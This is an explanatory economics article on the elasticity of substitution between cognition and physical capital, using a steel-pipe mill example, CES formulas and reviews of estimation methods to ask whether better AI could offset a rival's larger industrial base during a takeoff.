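# Estimates of how far knowledge can replace physical capital in production

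## What is being substituted for what

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input to production can replace another. The British economist John Hicks introduced it in 1932, and most estimates since then concern machines and workers in general. A narrower pair, knowledge inputs and physical capital, matters for the economics of advanced AI. Knowledge inputs are skilled work, software, research, designs and organisational know-how, whether people or AI supply them. Physical capital is equipment and structures, such as machines, factories, vehicles and power plants.

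That number affects whether a country with better AI could out-produce a rival with a larger industrial base (the stock of physical capital it can use for manufacturing) over a few years, for example in drones or ships. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, so the answer matters for security as well as trade. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the work that people do) and still win the race to industrial dominance. That state's factories may be decisive if σ between knowledge and machines is low, but they are a poor defence if it is high.

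### One mill, two inputs

Suppose a mill's output is 1,000 tonnes of steel pipe a day. Its inputs are 100 machines, including forming rolls, welders, saws and cranes, and 1,000 hours of thinking work a day, in which engineers set up the lines, planners schedule orders and inspectors work out why a weld failed. (Steel and electricity are inputs too, but suppose the mill can always buy enough of both.) A production function gives the most pipe the mill can make from each combination of machines and hours.

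The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other input stays fixed. If one more machine would add about 5 tonnes a day and one more hour of engineering and planning would add about half a tonne, the mill could replace one machine with roughly ten more hours of that work and still ship its 1,000 tonnes.

Each further machine takes more thinking to replace, so the rate of exchange will not stay at ten to one. A better schedule or fewer breakdowns will make up for the loss of the first machine, but by the twentieth the planners have used up the easy improvements. All the combinations that yield 1,000 tonnes form a curve of equal output, and σ describes how sharply that curve bends.

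The exact definition runs through prices: σ is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays the same. Prices come in because a mill that wants to keep its costs down moves along the curve until a machine's marginal product exceeds an hour's by the same factor as its price does. Suppose machines and thinking each take half of the mill's costs, and the price of a machine relative to an hour then doubles. Where the mill ends up depends on σ:

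| σ | Machines | Hours of thinking | Hours per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 1,207 | 14 |
| 1 | 71 | 1,414 | 20 |
| 2 | 44 | 1,778 | 40 |

The mill produces 1,000 tonnes in every row. It gets rid of more than half its machines when σ is 2, but keeps them all and pays the higher price when σ is 0.

### The CES formula

For a firm or a whole country, economists usually write the relation as a CES production function. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution, since σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

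Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output and K is physical capital. C is cognition, the total thinking work available for production from people and AI. Each is measured relative to a base year, so all three start at 1. The capital share α is the fraction of income that physical capital earns in the base year. In the mill, α is one half.

The formula reduces to a standard production function in three cases. At σ = 0 it becomes Y = min(K, C), which economists call fixed proportions. The scarcer input sets output, and any surplus of the other lies idle. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × C^(1−α), in which each input's share of income is constant. As σ grows without limit it becomes Y = αK + (1 − α)C, and the inputs are perfect substitutes. The Cobb-Douglas function long dominated growth theory. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain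 in *AI and jobs* that economists relaxed it because labour's share of income has been falling in rich countries since the 1980s, which a function with constant shares cannot reproduce.

The cases give very different results when one input grows much more than the other. If the pipe mill gets a hundred times as much cognition but no new machines, output stays the same under fixed proportions, rises about fiftyfold under perfect substitution, and rises tenfold under Cobb-Douglas. With σ at 0.5, output does not quite double, and adding more cognition will never raise it past double.

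Whenever σ is below 1, adding more cognition to the same machines raises output only up to a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) times the starting level. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. As everyday examples, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the self-checkout machine, which easily replaces a cashier, and the autopilot, which makes a pilot more valuable.

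Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use the same formula with a cognitive input that combines human work and AI, and assume that this input and machines are gross complements. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) make the case for this assumption in *Hardware and Software*. They reason from physics that every product requires both a physical action and a set of instructions for it, so "brawn" and "brains" are both indispensable. They allow a little substitution, since more material or energy can sometimes make up for worse instructions, and better instructions for less material. They expect more substitution where producers can choose among several methods than where only one exists.

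The premise seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A Cobb-Douglas mill also makes no pipe without machines, yet with any machines at all its output has no ceiling as cognition grows. So if σ is constant, the physics rules out values above 1 and allows any value from 0 to 1, inclusive. Across that range, the hundredfold increase in cognition could raise output by anything from nothing to tenfold. If σ varies with the mix of inputs, it could even exceed 1 over the range that matters and fall later, so only measurement can narrow the possibilities.

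### Four kinds of knowledge, and AI

Economists have records of older knowledge inputs, but no long records of AI cognition. The usual way of sorting these inputs goes back to *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth* (Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, 2006), which set out to count the lasting business assets that have no physical form. It sorts them into computerised information, which is mostly software; innovative property, such as research results and designs; and economic competencies, which combine organisation, staff training and brands. It estimates that American businesses invested about a trillion dollars in such assets in 1999, roughly as much as they spent on physical capital, and that software was less than 15 percent of the total. *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026), from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, uses much the same list and reports that the world total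 passed $10 trillion in 2025. Excluding brands, which have little to do with making pipe, and adding the daily work of skilled people leaves four kinds of knowledge input.

Skilled work is the closest match to AI cognition in function, since an engineer and a capable AI both decide what to do about new faults. The two differ in supply, because engineers take decades to raise and train, and an engineer who is busy in one mill cannot help in another.

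Software, like AI, can be in a thousand mills by tomorrow, but the programs in past data mostly followed fixed rules and could not deal with unforeseen faults. In *Hardware and Software*, Growiec and colleagues express human cognitive work as the product of technological knowledge, skill per worker and the number of workers. They express digital software, in which they include AI, as the product of technological knowledge, the quality of the algorithms and the stock of computing hardware.

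Research produces results, such as designs or processes, that every plant can use at once. AI cognition is one input to such results, so estimates of how finished research affects output do not measure how much thinking or laboratory time the research took. Much research also produces better machines. Such a capital-augmenting improvement lets each machine do the work of more than one, which is different from using thought in place of machines. Often someone must also build the new machine first.

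Organisational know-how is the least like AI. It is held in routines, manuals and the heads of key employees, and Corrado and colleagues stress that it is specific to the firm that built it up. In *The Economics of Intangible Capital*, Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference to storage. Anything without physical form has to be stored in a medium, such as a person, a document or a computer, and how well it can be copied depends on that medium. A method held by a team of workers is partly lost when it is transferred to a second site, while one written into software loses less. A truck or a pipe mill cannot be in two places at all. If AI systems come to hold what a firm's foremen know, this kind of knowledge will start to be copied like software, but past estimates come from a period when it was not.

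AI is growing much faster than all four. Investment in software and databases, the fastest-growing kind of intangible, rose by 7.3 percent a year in real terms from 2013 to 2023, according to The Jordan Times' *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level*. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. They multiply the roughly tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability by the roughly 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing hardware available to run models. Dollars of investment and numbers of running AI systems are different units, but no choice of units would eliminate a difference this large. While AI does only a small share of the world's thinking, its growth hardly changes C. Once AI does as much as people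 do, another year on that trend would multiply the total by about 13.

Another peculiarity, which bears on the 2.5-fold part of the estimate, is that computing hardware is itself physical capital. AI can be copied at almost no cost, but only until the copies fill the available chips. After that, more cognition requires better algorithms or more chips, data centres and electricity. A country short of factories in general may also be short of these. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka accordingly count computing hardware and robots within K, and expect them to limit growth once AI can do every task. For comparing the two rivals, it is more useful to count chips separately from rolling mills, since the country with the better AI may have plenty of one and few of the other.

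The rivals compete during a takeoff, a period in which AI capability rises very fast, most likely because AI has begun to do the research that improves AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The takeoff window is the first one to five years, when cognition has increased sharply and the industrial base has had little time to grow in response.

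An industrial explosion may come next, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, and the supply of human workers no longer limits industrial growth. Binder uses US data on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even with 2017 production methods. But he expects the first doubling of overall production, starting from today's economy, to take several years, so for much of the takeoff window each rival has to work with roughly the factories and equipment it began with.

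### Why the pair matters

Suppose the pipe mill installs a scheduling program and lets most of its planners go. In this case σ between software and labour is high, but that does not show whether the program can replace a welder or a forming roll, and it may well be unable to. In Growiec and colleagues' version of the production function, cognition is a CES mixture of human work and AI, with its own exponent. This inner exponent determines how easily AI replaces people, while the outer one determines how easily cognition, whether human or AI, replaces machines. Either exponent can take almost any value regardless of the other.

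Recent models of AI in the economy often assume a value for the outer elasticity without measuring it. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) combines traditional capital, labour and AI capital in one function with a single shared elasticity, guided by an estimate of 0.5 to 0.8 for substitution between information technology and labour. That estimate therefore also guides how easily AI can replace traditional capital, such as machine tools, in the model. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) sets the outer elasticity to 1 on the grounds that capital's share of income has been stable in the long run, but acknowledges that existing estimates for capital and labour concern traditional capital, not AI.

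The choice can reverse a result. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) keeps the two elasticities separate and examines when more AI raises wages. With the inner elasticity held at 2, so that AI replaces workers fairly easily, wages still rise if the outer elasticity is above about 0.67. Below that, the added thinking is too poor a substitute for physical capital, and wages fall.

Even the outer elasticity in that test has a plausible range based on estimates for capital and labour, and labour includes both mental and physical work. *Hardware and Software* groups physical work with machines because both perform physical action. An estimate for capital and labour therefore partly measures how easily a crane replaces human muscle, so it is probably too high as a guide to how well thought can replace the crane.

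## Working out the elasticity that would be needed

How high σ must be depends on whether the better AI has to get more output from the machines a country already has or match a rival that has more machines. The CES function gives an exact condition for each case.

### The same machines and unlimited thought

Hold physical capital at its base-year level, so that K = 1. The function then becomes

Y = [α + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

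When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks as cognition grows. At σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and C^ρ is simply 1/C, so a hundred times the cognition reduces it to 0.01. In the limit that term vanishes, which leaves the ceiling of α^(1/ρ) from the previous section. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), it is the same as

α^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same expression in another notation, (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the share of income that pays for whatever becomes unlimited. Their accounts of American private business also suggest a value for α. Capital's share of income averaged 0.35 between 1950 and 2023 and had reached 0.42 by the end of that period. With α at 0.4, output relative to the base year is as follows:

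| σ | 10 times the cognition | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 39 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | no ceiling |

The last column is extremely sensitive to σ. An estimate of 0.7 with a margin of 0.1 either way, which most economists would call precise, allows a ceiling from 4 to 39. The first column is much less sensitive, because higher ceilings take far more cognition to approach. At σ = 0.6, output reaches half its ceiling with about 4 times the cognition, while at σ = 0.8 it takes nearly 4,000 times. Whether σ is 0.6 or 0.8 therefore makes only a moderate difference over the first tenfold increase in cognition, but a large one over the next.

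As output approaches the ceiling, a growing share of income goes to the owners of machines. At σ = 0.6, physical capital's share rises from 40 percent to 76 percent with ten times the cognition and to 93 percent with a hundred times. Growiec and colleagues consider the limiting case in their 2026 paper on redistribution, where physical capital's share tends to 100 percent once AI can do every essential task. They expect that AI's own share may first rise sharply, before the shortage of machines begins to limit output. The size of that rise depends on how much of the existing capital, which people built for human operators, AI can also run. The table assumes that AI can run this capital, but a better plan doesn't make an old lathe with hand wheels more productive unless somebody is there to turn them.

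### Two rivals

Now let the leader, the country with the better AI, have physical capital of 1 and cognition of q. The rival has more capital, m, and cognition of c. Both have the same production function, and the units are those of the leader's economy before the takeoff, so c = 1 describes a rival with only as much thinking work as the leader had then. Their outputs are equal when

α + (1 − α)q^ρ = αm^ρ + (1 − α)c^ρ

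Solving for the leader's cognition gives

q^ρ = c^ρ − [α/(1 − α)](1 − m^ρ)

The term after the minus sign is the rival's advantage in machines. When σ is below 1, adding cognition lowers q^ρ towards zero, but q^ρ always stays positive. So if the right-hand side is zero or negative, no amount of cognition lets the leader catch up.

Whether that happens depends mostly on c, the rival's own cognition. With α = 0.4, σ = 0.6 and c = 1, the rival's limited cognition puts a ceiling on its output too, at 2.2 times the base level, however many factories it has. A leader with 5.2 times the rival's cognition reaches that level in its original factories, so a finite advantage in cognition can offset any capital gap.

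If c = 10, the rival would produce 2.6 with the same capital as the leader, whose output cannot exceed 4.0. The rival would reach 4.0 with 1.8 times the leader's capital, so that is the largest gap that unlimited cognition can offset. At c = 100, the largest gap is 1.1 times. A rival with 15 percent more machines would then always produce more than the leader, however good the leader's AI became.

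A low σ thus favours whichever side has more of the input that both are short of. While only the leader has strong AI, that input is cognition, so a low σ makes the leader's task slightly easier. To match a rival with twice the capital and c = 1, the leader needs 1.53 times the rival's cognition at σ = 0.6 and 1.59 times at σ = 1. Once both sides have strong AI, the scarce input is machines. The usual intuition that factories must win when inputs are hard to substitute holds only in this second case.

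At σ = 1 the condition reduces to q/c = m^(α/(1−α)), so the ratio of cognition the leader needs does not depend on how much the rival has. The leader needs 1.6 times the rival's cognition to offset a rival with twice its capital, and 4.6 times to offset one with ten times its capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* uses this Cobb-Douglas form in its baseline with a capital share of 0.33, at which 1.4 times the cognition offsets a doubling of capital. A modeller who chooses Cobb-Douglas for convenience therefore assumes that a modest lead in AI outweighs a large lead in physical capital.

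The same condition gives the lowest σ at which the leader can match the rival. With α at 0.4:

| Rival's capital, m | Rival's cognition, c | σ needed, leader has 10 times the rival's cognition | σ needed, leader has unlimited cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

If c were 1, a leader with ten times the rival's cognition would be ahead at both capital gaps for any σ above zero. In the cases shown, an estimate of σ below 0.6 would leave the leader behind in every row, and an estimate above 0.92 would put a leader with a tenfold advantage ahead in every row. Between those values, the result depends on the size of the capital gap and how much AI the rival has.

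When the rival has only twice the leader's capital, raising the leader's cognitive advantage from tenfold to infinite (the last column) lowers the required σ only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.61 in one case and from 0.77 to 0.72 in the other. The extra cognition helps more when the rival has ten times the capital, but that comparison assumes an infinite advantage.

### The weight on physical capital

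All these figures treat 40 percent of income as the return on machines and the remaining 60 percent as payment for thought. This assumption favours the leader, because much of the 60 percent pays for lifting, driving and welding. Jones and Tonetti put labour's share at about two thirds of American GDP and suppose that half of it, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive tasks. If AI can supply only those tasks, the other two thirds of the economy stays fixed, and α should be 0.67. Capital in the formula then includes manual workers as well as machines.

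At σ = 0.6, the results for different weights are:

| α | Output ceiling | Largest gap offset, c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | any | 19 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | any | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | any | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | any | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.67 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The four right-hand columns assume the leader has unlimited cognition. When α is above one half, the leader may be unable to catch even a rival with no new AI. When α is 0.67, a rival with three times the leader's machines and manual workers stays ahead however capable the leader's AI is. When α is 0.2, the leader can overcome a nineteenfold gap in machines and manual workers against a rival with c = 10, but hardly any gap against one with c = 100.

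National averages are also a rough guide to the industries that matter most in a contest to produce drones or ships. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share in making motor vehicles and parts averaged 0.43 between 1987 and 2017 and ended the period at 0.52. In retail trade it averaged 0.20. With α at 0.52 and σ at 0.6, a vehicle industry could raise its output by a factor of 2.7 at most through thought alone. The same formula gives retail a maximum factor of 11, though the true figure is surely lower because much of what shop workers do is physical.

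### Machines that count as more than one

So far, thinking has only taken the place of machines. A capital-augmenting improvement enters the formula differently, as a productivity term, B, that multiplies K:

Y = [α(BK)^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Suppose the engineers at the pipe mill find a cooling method that lets every machine run a quarter faster without extra breakdowns. B rises to 1.25, and the mill's 100 machines count as 125. If the leader and the rival have equal cognition, they tie when B = m, whatever the value of σ. An improvement that doubles what each machine does therefore fully offsets a rival's doubled capital, even under fixed proportions.

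With machines fixed, the ceiling is also multiplied by B. In the hardest case above for the leader, with σ = 0.6, α = 0.4 and a rival with c = 100, unlimited cognition alone could offset a capital gap of only 1.1. If the leader also doubled B, it could offset a gap of 2.4. A leader whose rival has good AI of its own would gain far more from a method that gets more out of every machine than from another hundredfold increase in thinking that only economises on machines.

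The two are harder to tell apart in practice than the algebra suggests. Jones and Tonetti ask whether a better computer should count as more machines or as a more productive user, and note that much of the literature assumes the first. In their model, production consists of separate tasks, each done by either capital or labour. A better computer then makes capital more productive in the tasks that computers do, but doesn't make people any better at the other tasks.

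Growiec and colleagues classify improvements differently in *Hardware and Software*. They count a truck that carries a bigger load on the same fuel as more capital, because someone had to build it and the national accounts include its quality in the value of the capital stock. They count a better organised production line as better software. This leaves no improvements to attribute to B. They also argue that B could not grow without limit, since thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that physical work and computation require.

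The physical argument seems sound for the very long run, but it is little help in judging whether a factory could get 20 or 100 percent more from its present equipment. Their accounting is still useful because it separates improvements that need a new machine, which have to wait for construction during a takeoff, from those that need only new instructions. The drawback is that it counts the mill's cooling method as cognition, so the ceiling limits the gain, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's terms the method would raise the ceiling. Anyone who takes σ from one framework and adds improvements to B from the other risks counting the same gain twice.

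Measured B does not resolve this. Jones and Tonetti calculate that it fell by 1.0 percent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. It rose by 2.6 percent a year in agriculture and by 9.5 percent in computers and electronics from 1987, and hardly changed in motor vehicles. B can fall without machines getting worse, because firms that automate more tasks spread their capital over more of them, leaving less for each automated task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's productivity in the tasks it performed grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labour's in its own tasks. B is therefore a poor measure of how much know-how has improved machines, because it combines that improvement with the effect of spreading capital over more tasks.

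### What the models assume

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, come closest to addressing the question. They built their model to explain why AI researchers and economists have such different expectations. A physical sector and an intelligence sector each combine labour with their own capital, and a CES function combines the two outputs. In one simulation, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years and AI capital doubles every six months. With the elasticity of substitution between the two outputs (σ) at 0.6, wages rise quickly and then level off. In another simulation, with slower growth in AI and σ raised to 1.33, wages do not level off.

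They state that nobody has measured σ between the two sectors directly. They take 0.6 from the middle of a range that economists have estimated for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one. They also test values from 0.5 to 0.9. They set the weight on the physical sector at 0.2 to illustrate a path on which wages first rise and then fall. With that weight, the ceiling formula gives ceilings from 5 to about 2 million over their range for σ. Their qualitative result, that intelligence saturates, holds across that range, but at the upper end saturation is too remote to matter.

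They also divide the sectors by whether work can be done remotely, not by how much thought it takes. Only remote work counts as part of the intelligence sector, so surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector because someone has to do them in person. Within the intelligence sector, they allow for a further kind of diminishing return, since more AI capital may yield less than proportionally more useful intelligence. This slows the approach to the ceiling but doesn't lower it. Once AI does all the work of that sector, a hundred times the AI capital gives about 76 times the intelligence with their baseline exponent of 0.94, and about 16 times with 0.6, the lowest value they try.

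As evidence of saturation, they point out that research productivity has been falling and that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, despite the enormous fall in the cost of computing. Both facts are compatible with σ below 1, but σ = 1 would also predict them. Under Cobb-Douglas, an input that earns 4 percent of income and grows by 25 percent a year adds only one point to growth.

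Jones and Tonetti offer sharper evidence. In private business, the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. Under Cobb-Douglas the share would have stayed constant, so the fall suggests that σ is below 1. But this evidence is about substitution between computers and the rest of the economy, which is mostly people, so it can't show how easily better thinking replaces physical capital such as a crane.

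*Hardware and Software* gives a higher figure, σ = 0.83 for the United States from 1968 to 2019. In it, Growiec and colleagues combine "hardware", meaning machines and manual work, with "software", meaning cognitive work and computer programs. They found no earlier evidence on the model's parameters, so they chose a set rather than estimating one. The chosen set roughly reproduced average growth of 2.7 percent, a labour share of 0.61 and a wage premium of about 10 percent for cognitive over manual work. They rejected sets that made the labour share or the premium swing implausibly. With seven parameters and only three averages to match, many other sets could fit.

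As a check, they tried a second measure of how jobs had changed, in which the cognitive part of labour grew by 29 percentage points instead of 6. σ stayed at 0.83, but this is weaker support than it seems, because another free parameter, the assumed rate of technical progress, fell from 1.5 to 0.7 percent a year and offset the change.

Growth over the past fifty years can hardly distinguish an elasticity of 0.83 from one of 0.6, which is a deeper reason to be cautious about 0.83. In their data, software grew by 3.5 percent a year and hardware by 1.8 percent, so the ratio of software to hardware rose by a factor of about 2.3 in half a century. For a change that small, the formula with their weight of 0.44 gives practically the same total growth at σ = 0.6 as at σ = 0.83. Only the division of income would differ noticeably, with hardware's share rising from 37 to 51 percent at σ = 0.6 and from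 42 to 46 percent at σ = 0.83. Yet the ceilings are 3.4 at σ = 0.6 and 61 at σ = 0.83, and the two values give very different results for a hundredfold increase in cognition.

Jones and Tonetti assume the lowest value, 0.3, but their elasticity is between tasks. In their model, capital and labour are perfect substitutes within a task, but there is little substitution between tasks, so the tasks that improve most slowly, the "weak links", hold back everything else. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The choice of 0.3 again relies on estimates for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti treat those estimates as an upper bound, because firms can also respond to prices by moving whole tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable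 than the tasks are.

Tasks now done by software account for 2 percent of GDP. In the paper's static examples, making them all infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 percent, even at σ = 0.5. Cognitive tasks account for a third of GDP, and making them all infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (the paper gives 18), by 50 percent at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its current level at 0.75. Over time, the results depend on how fast automation spreads. If the economy continues on the pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

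In those simulations, human labour is scarce while machines keep improving and accumulating. The two rivals in a takeoff have the opposite shortage, because thought is abundant and machines are fixed. The elasticity of 0.3 between tasks applies to them only if thinking tasks and physical tasks are as hard to substitute for each other as tasks in general, which the paper does not test. If it did apply, the leader would fall short in every row of the table of required elasticities.

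Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Its own argument suggests a narrower conclusion, because it expects the remaining limits to be physical ones such as energy, and how far thinking can overcome those depends on another elasticity of the same kind. The robots also have to be built, so they add to K rather than remove the need for it.

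*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises a better objection. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity in all tasks at once, but in practice firms have good reason to aim research at the task that is holding them back. Coey also proposes separate stocks of digital workers and of ideas about AI, so that AI could improve itself faster than the rest of technology, but concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Of these proposals, directed research matters most for the two rivals. If machines are the bottleneck, a leader who aims research at them and succeeds in raising B escapes the ceiling whatever σ is.

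How much AI research could raise machines' productivity is uncertain, but the model's calibration gives a sense of scale. In the private-business version, machines' productivity within their tasks grows by about 4 percent a year and doubles in 17 years. In the computer-industry version, it grows by 10 percent a year and doubles in 7. Some of those gains came from new equipment. To offset a rival's doubled capital within the takeoff window, AI research would have to double this productivity in one to five years, mostly on machines already installed.

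## Estimating the elasticity and judging an estimate

Most models of AI borrow σ from estimates for capital and labour. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 published estimates from 121 studies. About three quarters lie between 0 and 1, 21 percent are above 1, and 4 percent are negative, though a negative elasticity makes little economic sense. A modeller could find support for any value from 0 to 1.5. Much of this spread comes from differences in method. Similar difficulties arise with any pair of inputs, so capital and labour are a good example of how economists estimate σ and where an estimate can go wrong.

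### A worked example

Suppose two mills, one in town A and one in town B, make the same steel pipe with the same technology, but wages are 20 percent higher in town B.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Wage per hour | $25 | $30 |
| Cost of using a machine for a day | $370 | $370 |
| Machines | 100 | 105 |
| Hours of labour a day | 2,000 | 1,917 |
| Machines per 1,000 hours | 50.0 | 54.8 |

The hours and wages come from the payroll. The mills own their machines and pay no rent on them, so the daily cost of a machine has to be calculated. Suppose a machine costs $1 million, loses 10 percent of its value each year, and ties up money that could earn a real return of 3.5 percent elsewhere. Using it then costs $135,000 a year, or about $370 a day. Economists usually measure the stock of machines indirectly too, by adding up past investment and subtracting wear.

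Next comes the choice of a production function. The CES function, with labour L in place of cognition and a productivity term for each input, is

Y = [α(BK)^ρ + (1 − α)(AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

B is the productivity of capital, as before, and A is the productivity of labour. Economists call the mill's cost-minimising rule, that marginal products are in the same ratio as prices, a first-order condition. With w for the wage and r for the cost of using a machine, it becomes, in logarithms,

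log(K/L) = constant + σ log(w/r) + (σ − 1) log(B/A)

The two mills share a technology, so the last term is the same for both, and any difference in their mix of inputs must come from prices. The mill in town B uses 9.5 percent more machines per hour of labour, or 0.091 in logarithms, and the relative wage there is 20 percent higher, or 0.182. Dividing 0.091 by 0.182 gives σ = 0.5. With data on thousands of mills, an economist would fit a straight line to log(K/L) against log(w/r) and take its slope as the estimate.

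An error in the cost of machines that affects both mills equally does not change the estimate, which depends only on the differences between them. Errors that vary from mill to mill are more serious. For example, if workers in town B are 5 percent more productive per hour, part of their higher wage pays for skill, and the true σ is 0.32.

Random errors in the measured prices also flatten the line. In the equation above, the slope is σ, so these errors bias the estimate towards 0. Many studies instead compare relative spending on the two inputs, rK/wL, with their relative price. The slope is then σ − 1, so the errors bias the estimate of σ towards 1. Imperfect data can therefore make production look like fixed proportions (σ = 0) in the first equation and Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) in the second.

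The choice of production function can also bias the estimate. The CES function is hard to fit directly, so many studies use an approximation that Jan Kmenta published in 1967. It adds one term to the Cobb-Douglas function, with a coefficient that is zero when σ is 1. If the data are too noisy to estimate that coefficient well, the estimate of σ may come out near 1 without good evidence for that value. The translog function, a common alternative, includes the squares and products of the logarithms of all the inputs. It lets σ differ between pairs of inputs and vary with their mix, but it has more coefficients to estimate.

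### Substitution or new technology

Estimating σ by following one mill over time is harder than comparing two mills in the same year, because technology changes along with prices. Suppose that over 20 years the wage doubles relative to the cost of a machine, and the number of machines per hour of labour also doubles. If technical change was neutral, raising A and B equally, σ must be 1. But suppose A doubled relative to B, which takes growth of only about 3.5 percent a year. The right-hand side of the equation then rises by σ log 2 − (σ − 1) log 2, which equals log 2 for any σ, so elasticities of 0.2 and 5 both fit the data perfectly.

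Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that time series of output, inputs and marginal products cannot identify σ unless the economist makes an assumption about technology or finds price changes independent of it. The usual assumption is that the ratio of A to B stays constant or grows at a constant rate. Oberfield and Raval (2021) describe how much this choice affects the estimates in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. In 1976, Ernst Berndt assumed neutral change and found a σ of 1 for the United States. Later studies that allowed A and B to grow at different rates found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

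Even when the assumption is correct, the usual methods may miss the true value. Miguel León-Ledesma, Peter McAdam and Alpo Willman showed this in 2010 by generating artificial data with a known σ and trying to recover it. They recommended fitting the production function and the first-order conditions together as a system, with the same σ in every equation. They also recommended normalisation, which expresses output and inputs relative to a base point. At that point α equals capital's share of income, so the economist can take it from the accounts instead of estimating it along with σ. Without normalisation, their estimates of σ tended towards 1.

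Klump, McAdam and Willman had already used a normalised system on American data for 1953 to 1998 and found a σ of 0.5 to 0.6. Normalised estimates still vary widely. *OECD labour share trends* (Del Río and Rebelo, 2025) lists others for the United States of 0.18, 0.44 to 0.72, and 0.82 to 0.86, from overlapping periods. The study that found 0.18 reported 0.62 without normalisation.

Del Río and Rebelo fitted normalised systems to 29 rich countries, far more than most earlier studies covered, and let the growth rates of A and B change over time. Capital and labour were probably gross complements in most countries. The estimates also imply that B fell almost everywhere, as it did in Jones and Tonetti's accounts for American business. The estimated fall in B depends on the estimate of σ, since both come from the same equations.

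### Prices and profits

Comparing places avoids part of the problem, but only if the difference in wages has a cause unrelated to the mills' technology. If the mill in town B had adopted a process that needs more machines and also lets it pay higher wages, an economist comparing the two towns would mistake an effect of technology for substitution.

Oberfield and Raval deal with this by looking for outside causes of wage differences. They use the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants, to compare plants in the same narrow industry across local labour markets. Some places specialise in services or other non-manufacturing industries that are growing nationally, so local factories have to pay more to keep their workers. Other places have a pleasant climate, so people accept lower pay to live there. The resulting estimates lie between about 0.3 and 0.6, close to those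 from a simple comparison of wages. They hardly change when buildings are excluded from capital, which suggests that they are relevant to equipment such as machine tools.

Raval's earlier study of such plants, *The micro elasticity of substitution and non‐neutral technology*, finds that capital's share of costs is lower where local wages are higher. This is evidence against Cobb-Douglas that requires little modelling. In the pipe example, capital's share is 43 percent in town A and 40 percent in town B, but under Cobb-Douglas it would be the same in both.

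Profits cause a different error. Suppose the mill in town A has $100,000 a day left after paying for steel and electricity. Wages take $50,000 and the use of machines costs $37,000, so the remaining $13,000 is pure profit from charging a markup over costs. An economist who counts everything not paid to workers as the return on machines will put the cost of a machine at $500 a day instead of $370. If profits later rise, machines will seem more expensive but the mill won't cut back on them, so the estimate of σ will be too low.

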